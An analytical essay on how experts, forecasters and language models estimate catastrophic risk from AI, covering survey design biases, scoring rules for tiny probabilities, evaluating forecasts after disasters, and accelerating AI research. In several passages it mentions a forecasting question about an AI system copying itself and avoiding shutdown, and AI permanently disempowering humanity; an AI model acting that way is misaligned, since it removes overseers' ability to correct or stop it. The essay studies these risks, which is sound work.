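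The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result well. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, so they didn't disagree about whether it was coming. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether independent testers would discover, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

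Most of the gap between the two groups closed when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put the probability of such an outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group said 2045. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how fast the harm would come and how complete it would be. A single figure for "existential catastrophe by 2100" makes this look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

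### Surveys, panels and language models

The largest survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to three versions of the extinction question, each put to a different group.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
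| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Yet the researchers' median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Shortening the horizon from forever to 100 years didn't change the median. The researchers may think the danger will come within a century or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

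*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent source, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which has 339 founding members from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the organisers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

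These answers imply a very heavy tail when compared with the panel's 62% for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2050. Suppose every such event killed at least 50 people and the death tolls followed the power law fitted to wars, which had the highest ξ of the records in the earlier table. The chance of one that killed 800 million people by 2050 would then be about 0.015%, less than a hundredth of the panel's 2%. Either the experts expect a global catastrophe to come from a separate mechanism, like Sornette's dragon kings, or they didn't compare their two answers.

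In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI models the same kind of question for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Its dashboard reports the unweighted median forecast of four leading language models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2050 figure is three times the human panel's, and the individual models' forecasts for that date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute justifies using the models by their scores on short-range questions, which the next section examines.

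In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked language models from 33 developers the first question from the researcher survey, word for word. Each model was asked on 6 November, five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer among the 241 models in the analysis was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers.

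| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | – | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 10% of humanity dies | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
| Four language models, 2026 | 10% of humanity dies | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | – |
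| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | – | 10% |

All the figures are medians. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are similar. As of March 2026, its users' average estimate of the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

### Why 241 models are not 241 witnesses

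Treated as independent estimates, the models' answers would be very precise. Their standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, so the standard error of an average over 241 of them would be only 0.3 points. But that calculation works only if the models make unrelated mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth two. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten, and adding a million more would not raise the number above ten.

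The correlation is probably high, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including the published surveys and the arguments about them. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. Comparing their answers also can't reveal an error that all the models share. If the published estimates are ten times too high, models that learned from them will agree on a figure that is too high by the same factor.

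Some of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that models simply copy published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best guesses but raised the upper end of their stated ranges. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give a figure near 10%. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence about the models' training data than about the risk.

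AIRO has a smaller version of the same problem. Its four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share a bias. Taking the median of the four limits the effect of one outlier but wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

### Ten per cent in 18 of 24 areas

The 2026 MIT study shows how much the design of a question can affect the answer. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 areas of AI risk, from toxic content to weapons, assuming "business as usual", with no new safeguards. In 18 areas, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and hacking.

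The expert panel gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of that figure. The two studies measured different things.

| | MIT study | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity |
| Other ways to qualify | At least \$100 billion in damage, or the worst level of several other harms | None |
| Format | 100 points spread over five levels of severity | A probability for one event |
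| Summary | Mean | Median |

The death threshold alone differs by a factor of about 800, and an outcome can count as catastrophic on MIT's scale without any deaths. MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale, lists ten kinds of harm and told experts to use the most severe level reached by any kind of harm. "Global loss of privacy" and a "global breakdown of truth and trust" both count as catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

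The financial threshold is especially easy to meet. The researchers first set it at \$10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that in a year. The question asks about harm "over the next 5 years" and doesn't require a single event, so an expert could reasonably add up the losses. A kind of fraud that costs \$20 billion a year would total \$100 billion over five years without any disaster.

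The panel's question about 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage is a closer match. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. If that figure assumes the event happens by 2050, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. Both numbers are close to MIT's higher results. The match is imperfect because the panel's death threshold is much lower, but the similar numbers suggest that the definition of the event accounts for most of the seventyfold gap.

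The points system probably raised the figures too. An expert with no idea how bad an outcome will be may spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest put nothing there, the average would be 5%. In the MIT data, every area was at 5% or higher, even when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards, including areas such as AI tools that work less accurately for some groups of people. I doubt that so many experts separately saw a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe in every area. Splitting the top level into "a million deaths", "100 million deaths" and "extinction" might also have drawn more points to the severe end, because people tend to put some points in every box.

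The mean is also sensitive to a few high answers. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. In the researcher survey, the mean was three times the median. The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but comparing one study's mean with another's median exaggerates the disagreement between them.

Finally, the 18 areas can't simply be combined. If each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

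$$1 - 0.9^{18} = 85\%.$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The areas also overlap, so an AI-designed germ weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study's averages are consistent with any total from 21.5%, the figure for the highest single area, to 100%. The low end would be possible if all the catastrophes came from the same few scenarios.

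### Anchors, volunteers and the top of the list

People who have no firm number in mind tend to stay close to any number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers tested this on college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of about a million. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

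Nobody knows how much this applies to experts. In the discussion of the results, an institute staff member argued that experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the format lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of ten, the tournament's 3% would become 0.3%.

The reading list for tournament participants may also have anchored their answers. It included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

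A question's framing can mislead the people who report forecasts as well as those who make them. The Forecasting Research Institute announced its expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*. It had to revise the accompanying report because one question had asked for a prediction about other people's judgements rather than about the world.

The choice of respondents matters just as much. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as in the researcher survey. The median answer was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts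 dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Suppose 100 researchers in a field of 1,000 put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 1%. The average across the whole field is 3.9%. If half of the worried researchers answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the survey's average will be 11.4%. The median is 1% in both cases, which is one good reason to report it.

Selection can also push the figures down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Someone who has never heard the argument for a danger may give that danger a low probability for that reason alone. Organisers who invite only safety specialists get people who know the arguments, but most of those specialists chose the field because they found the arguments convincing.

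Ranking risks creates another bias, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006. The item at the top of a list of uncertain estimates is likely to be there partly because its estimate is too high. If 24 risks all had a true probability of 5%, and estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the highest estimate would usually be about 19%, close to MIT's top figure. The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move it further when the estimates are less reliable. But this corrects only for errors that differ between risks, so it doesn't help if the experts are too worried or too relaxed about all 24.

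### Why the estimates may be too low

Most of these biases would make the published figures too high, but there are also reasons to suspect they are too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across that result and three standard AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

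People who expected slow progress had less reason to expect a catastrophe soon, so the 2022 figures for 2030 and 2050 are especially suspect. The effect on longer forecasts is less clear, because the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100 and still put the probability of a catastrophe at only 0.12%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, although the experts did better on AI progress. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Weighting participants by their scores on those questions, much as Cooke's model does, would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

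The definitions also leave out some terrible outcomes. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so a world in which AI permanently ruled a few million people would not qualify. The panel counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills a tenth of humanity within five years, which excludes a decline of the same size spread over 20 years.

An upper bound based on these answers would have to be high enough to cover most respondents' estimates. In the researcher survey, a bound that covered 95% of respondents would be 70%. Some well-known experts would still be above it, such as Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%. The true probability may also lie outside the range of the researchers' estimates, since they read the same literature and have seen no AI catastrophe.

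## Whether anyone's skill with very small probabilities can be checked

A good forecasting record on ordinary questions may be very weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities, because of how scoring rules work. This matters when people use past accuracy to choose between forecasts of the same risk that differ by a factor of thousands. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on past accuracy to justify using language models in AIRO.

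A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability $q$. The Brier score is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
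|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If the event doesn't happen, both forecasters get almost perfect scores. If it does, their Brier scores are about equally bad, but the logarithmic penalty is three times as large for the lower forecast.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is $p$, stating $q$ instead adds this much to the expected penalty:

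$$\text{Brier: } (q-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Logarithmic: } p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Forecasting 1% for a one-in-a-million risk worsens the Brier score by about 0.0001 on average, the same as forecasting 51% for a fair coin toss. The Brier and logarithmic scores can also rank two wrong forecasts differently. If the true probability is 1 in 500, a forecast of 1% is five times too high and a forecast of one in a million is 2,000 times too low. On average, the one-in-a-million forecast gets the better Brier score, but the 1% forecast gets the better logarithmic score.

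### From two trillion forecasts to a thousand

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no scoring rule adequately penalises people who overestimate very small risks. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always states the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score.

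We can derive these numbers from the formulas above. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below G's floor, $\epsilon = 0.01$, which happens on one question in 100. Adding up G's extra penalty over those questions gives an average disadvantage, per question asked, of

$$\text{Logarithmic: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{4} = 0.000025 \qquad\qquad \text{Brier: } \frac{\epsilon^3}{3} = 0.00000033.$$

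This small difference has to show through a lot of luck, since even F gets a bad score whenever an unlikely event happens. The variance of F's score on a single question is 0.25 with the logarithmic rule and 0.039 with the Brier rule. In the thought experiment F and G answer *different* questions, so each has separate luck. If $V$ is the variance and $d$ is G's average disadvantage, the number of questions each must answer is

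$$N = 1.645^2 \times \frac{2V}{d^2},$$

or about 2 billion with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they used only the powers of $\epsilon$ and left out the constants.

A different design would need far fewer questions. If F and G answer the same questions, luck affects their scores equally on the 99% of questions where they agree, so it cancels when their scores are compared. The variance of the difference between their logarithmic scores falls from 0.5 to 0.000025. If organisers also ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, they avoid the questions that can't distinguish F from G.

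| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 100% | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

(The last two rows are rough, because they depend on only about five events that happen.)

Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, so the lower rows are more realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systematic overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, then by the rule of three they have probably been overestimating.

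Their argument still works for much smaller risks. The number of questions in the last row is inversely proportional to the floor. If G never goes below one in a million and every true probability is lower than that, telling the two forecasters apart takes about 11 million questions with the logarithmic score. No tournament will ask that many. Even 300 independent questions about AI would be hard to find, because most outcomes depend on how fast the technology improves. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the formula that reduced 241 language models to about ten independent ones also reduces 300 questions to about ten.

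Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The penalty is infinite when an event given zero probability happens, so they say a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should choose the high end. This is true only in a limited sense. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5%. That is the average of the two values and so the person's actual probability, even though nearly all of it comes from the high value.

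### The record of the 2022 tournament

The participants in the 2022 tournament have a track record on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they were not simply underestimating technological change in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 to \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost \$7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did.

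The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts a disaster does very well on such questions until a disaster happens.

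Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so neither superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of extinction risk, nor experts, who gave higher ones, can claim that their estimates come from greater accuracy. But the low correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which can hide a real correlation.

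Even 38 questions chosen to test small probabilities would have been too few. Suppose one forecaster gave 1% to all 38 events, another gave one in a million, and none of the events happened. The result would favour the second forecaster by only 1.5 to 1. AIRO, whose models estimate a 0.47% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, has the same problem. Testing whether events given that probability really are that likely would take about 640 independent questions with probabilities of that size, even if none of the events happened.

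The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Long-range skill therefore exists on some subjects, but the study deliberately excluded any kind of change with a base rate below 5%, so it can't show whether anyone has such skill with smaller probabilities.

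### Scoring a whole tail

A forecaster could give a probability distribution for the severity of AI incidents instead of a single probability. We could then score it against every incident, which would use far more data. But Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that scores can't reliably identify the features that matter most in extreme value theory, such as the shape parameter ξ.

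The proof replaces a tiny share, $\lambda$, of a thin-tailed curve with a fat-tailed one. However small $\lambda$ is, the fat tail eventually dominates, so the mixture has the fat tail's ξ. But the expected score changes only slightly, and the change approaches zero as $\lambda$ does. For any proper score, some forecast with the wrong ξ therefore scores almost as well as the truth.

In the worked example from extreme value theory, the threshold and scale are both 1,000 deaths. Suppose the true tail has ξ = 0.5, and a rival forecaster uses a mixture of 99.9% that tail and 0.1% a tail with ξ = 1.5. For an incident past the threshold, the rival's probability of more than 800 million deaths is about 14,000 times too high. Yet the rival's curve is always at least 99.9% as high as the true curve, so the rival's logarithmic score can be worse by at most 0.001 per incident. After 62 incidents of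 any size, the data can favour the true curve by at most 1.06 to 1.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and proposes checking tails more directly. We can compare the forecast with how often events pass a high threshold and by how much. This is a sensible check for rainfall, but it needs events above the threshold.

The theorem doesn't rule out using the Brier or logarithmic score, both of which are proper, to score the probability of one fixed event, such as an AI incident with more than 100,000 deaths. Brehmer and Strokorb note that in practice people often care about less extreme quantities, such as the loss that only one day in 100 exceeds, and scores can handle those. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that judging forecasts of rare events may take very large samples even with a suitable score.

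### Judging forecasts after a disaster

The public usually checks forecasts only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards people who always predict calamity. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had foreseen it, but rarely asked how many other crises they had predicted. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeals court later cleared the scientists.

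Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible forecast each time. The other, an "extremist", took that forecast and added 2.5 standard deviations. Across all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looked better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the best forecaster.

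The extremist's advantage comes from selecting cases by their outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast looks too low on the days that turned out worst. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its demand forecast was too low. If the shop reviews the forecast only on such days, its forecaster has a reason to exaggerate demand.

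A fair check instead selects cases by the forecast. About a tenth of all the events to which someone gave a 10% chance should have happened. Another remedy is a weighted score, which counts performance only at high thresholds but includes the days when nothing extreme happened. In the simulation, a score of this kind clearly separated the best forecaster (0.018) from the extremist (0.575), but barely separated the best forecaster from a third (0.019), who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run average pattern.

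In further experiments, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than the plain logarithmic score at identifying the right forecast. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, the difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A classic theorem shows that no equally strict test is more likely to pick out the right forecaster than one based on this ratio.

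For AI, the selection currently favours the opposite mistake, because with no catastrophe on record, whoever gave the lowest probability looks best. An incident with 100,000 deaths would reverse the ranking, even if nobody changed their forecast. Deadlines also distort the comparison. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes scheduled events, such as elections, from events that can happen at any time, as most disasters can. A question like "Will this happen by 2030?" could be settled as yes tomorrow, but can't be settled as no until 2030. A review in 2027 that counts only settled questions would therefore include the disasters that had happened and leave out those that hadn't.

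### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasts for 2100 can't be graded until then, so *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes grading people on how well they predict one another. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and look for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

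Rewarding people for agreeing doesn't guarantee that they work hard on their estimates. Suppose three people have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They can all say zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues argue that if one of them is known to work hard, and hard work leads everyone to the same answer, the others have to work hard too to win.

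In a test of the idea, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the actual outcomes, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third's. On a second measure, which also used the low and high ends of people's ranges, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse. But this measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points on a person's range, so people do best on average by giving the same number for all five. That makes it a poor test of skill with tails. None of the questions concerned a tiny probability either.

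The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average, with errors that are independent of everyone else's. Nobody can check this assumption for extinction. If all forecasters share a bias, the method rewards them for reproducing it. A forecaster who believes the risk is one in a million but expects the other team's median to be 0.38% will win the prize by saying 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so future participants can start from those numbers and make small adjustments.

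Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's answers is only a "silver standard". They propose asking for such a prediction alongside every long-range question, so that organisers can later check how closely accuracy about the other team's answers matches accuracy about the events themselves. This would be a useful test for events that happen reasonably often, but for one-in-a-million events it has the same shortage of outcomes as any other check.

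### Lightning strikes and simulated worlds

Another proposal is to help people use small numbers consistently. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) explains that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning may give people a better sense of scale.

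Comparing probabilities with a known risk, such as lightning, can test whether someone understands the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. But we know the risk of lightning because we can count the victims, and a forecaster can look it up. Placing AI extinction above or below lightning still requires a separate judgement about AI.

Consistency checks have the same limitation. If someone puts the annual risk of nuclear war at 1% and expects it to stay constant, the risk over a century should be 63%. Tetlock and colleagues note that some people add the years up and say 100%, while others average them and say 1%. A consistency check exposes both mistakes. But a forecaster who says 1% a year and 63% a century passes, and so does one who says one in a million a year and 1 in 10,000 a century, although their estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

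Morris also suggests testing forecasters in simulated worlds. For example, the organisers could set the true probability of a blackout in a computer model of a power grid at one in a million and see whose estimates come close, without needing millions of real events. Such a test could identify people who reason well about chains of unlikely failures when they have a description of the system. It couldn't show that they would also do well when nobody has such a description, as with future AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

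### Smaller AI harms as a test

The remaining option is to score people on AI events that happen often enough to tally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones if the questions are unambiguous, because a person's record on some milestones is evidence about their skill at predicting others.

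Forecasts of harms can be scored too, where there are enough harms to count. Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries to a language model would exceed a danger threshold that no query in the test had reached. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the log-normal baseline. They could measure these errors because they could generate as many new queries as they needed. Organisers would have to wait for real-world incidents, but a few hundred questions a year about fraud, cyberattacks and accidents could still show who systematically exaggerates risks of around 1%.

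Success on those questions would be good evidence that someone can forecast the next fraud or cyberattack. As with the test questions in Cooke's method, its value for judging forecasts of extinction depends on whether the same knowledge is useful for both. The questions also have to be ones that people who disagree about extinction answer differently. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed strongly about the long run but gave similar answers to many short-run questions.

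The question in the 2023 follow-up about whether testers would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown did divide the two groups. According to the interview with Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%. Those numbers imply that their estimate would fall to about 0.09% if testers found no such system, so the outcome they considered 99% likely would hardly change their minds.

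## Risks that change with the technology and with people's responses

Forecasters' track records come from past questions, and statistical tail estimates come from past events. Both are evidence about next year only if the process that produces the events stays the same. In AI, that process is changing quickly, and people change it further when they respond to the danger.

### A clean record from a changing process

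Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

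The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions properly.

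A record without incidents gives a weaker upper bound on future risk if that risk is rising. Four years without an incident that killed 100,000 people give an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability, at 95% confidence, if that probability is constant. Suppose instead that the expected number of such incidents doubles every year. The fifth year then has 16 times the expected number of the first, which is more than the first four years combined (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15). The upper bound for the fifth year, at the same confidence level, is about 96%.

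A longer clean record wouldn't help if the risk doubled every year, because each year would carry more risk than all the earlier years combined. Even if the risk grew by only 10% a year, the upper bound on the next year's risk would stay above 25%, however long the clean record.

Nobody knows how fast danger rises with ability, which is what METR measured. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

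Close observers have also misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The pace could rise again, because faster research produces better models, which can speed up research further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how strong this effect already is. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, that work has to speed up by the square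 of that factor, or four to nine times.

Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a factor of perhaps ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally report. A naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. However, the calculation is sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same steps give a factor of only about three before allowing for harder ideas.

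### Sudden jumps

Risk can also stay near zero for years and then jump. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a quantity $\alpha$ that varies at random, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$ the loss $Y$ is zero. Above it, the system moves abruptly to a different state and the loss can be enormous. Since no loss happens without a crossing,

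$$P(Y > y) \le P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c)$$

for any positive loss $y$. A ceiling on the probability of crossing is therefore a ceiling on the probability of every loss, however large.

Suppose $\alpha$ is drawn each year from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 10. The mean is 6 in the first year and rises by 1 each year.

| Year | Average of α | Chance of crossing |
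|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 in 740 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 in 6 |

There is about a 98% chance that the first three years pass without any loss. In that case, loss records would provide no data to fit and no warning, but someone tracking $\alpha$ could detect the danger in advance. Perrier therefore suggests monitoring quantities like $\alpha$ and keeping them well away from their thresholds.

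Perrier also claims that, for extreme losses, the probability of the loss becomes almost equal to the probability of crossing the threshold. This is true only if the distance beyond the threshold needed to produce a loss of $y$ shrinks to zero as $y$ grows. In the paper's example, that distance grows with the loss, so the largest losses can be far less likely than a crossing. The ceiling still holds despite this mistake. The harder problem is that nobody knows which quantity to monitor in a real AI system, or where its threshold is. If the threshold in the example were 8 instead of 10, the first-year risk would be 2.3%.

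### Failures that happen together

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an AI agent, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more copies fail on the same day is about 2 in $10^{20}$.

Now suppose that on one day in 200, an unusual input exposes a flaw in all the copies, giving each a 50% chance of failing that day. On other days, each fails about 0.75% of the time. Each copy still fails on 1% of days, and the company still sees an average of one failure a day. But the chance of 20 or more failures on the same day is now about 1 in 200. The correlation between any two copies is only about 0.12. Someone who tested a single copy once a day would get the same results in both cases.

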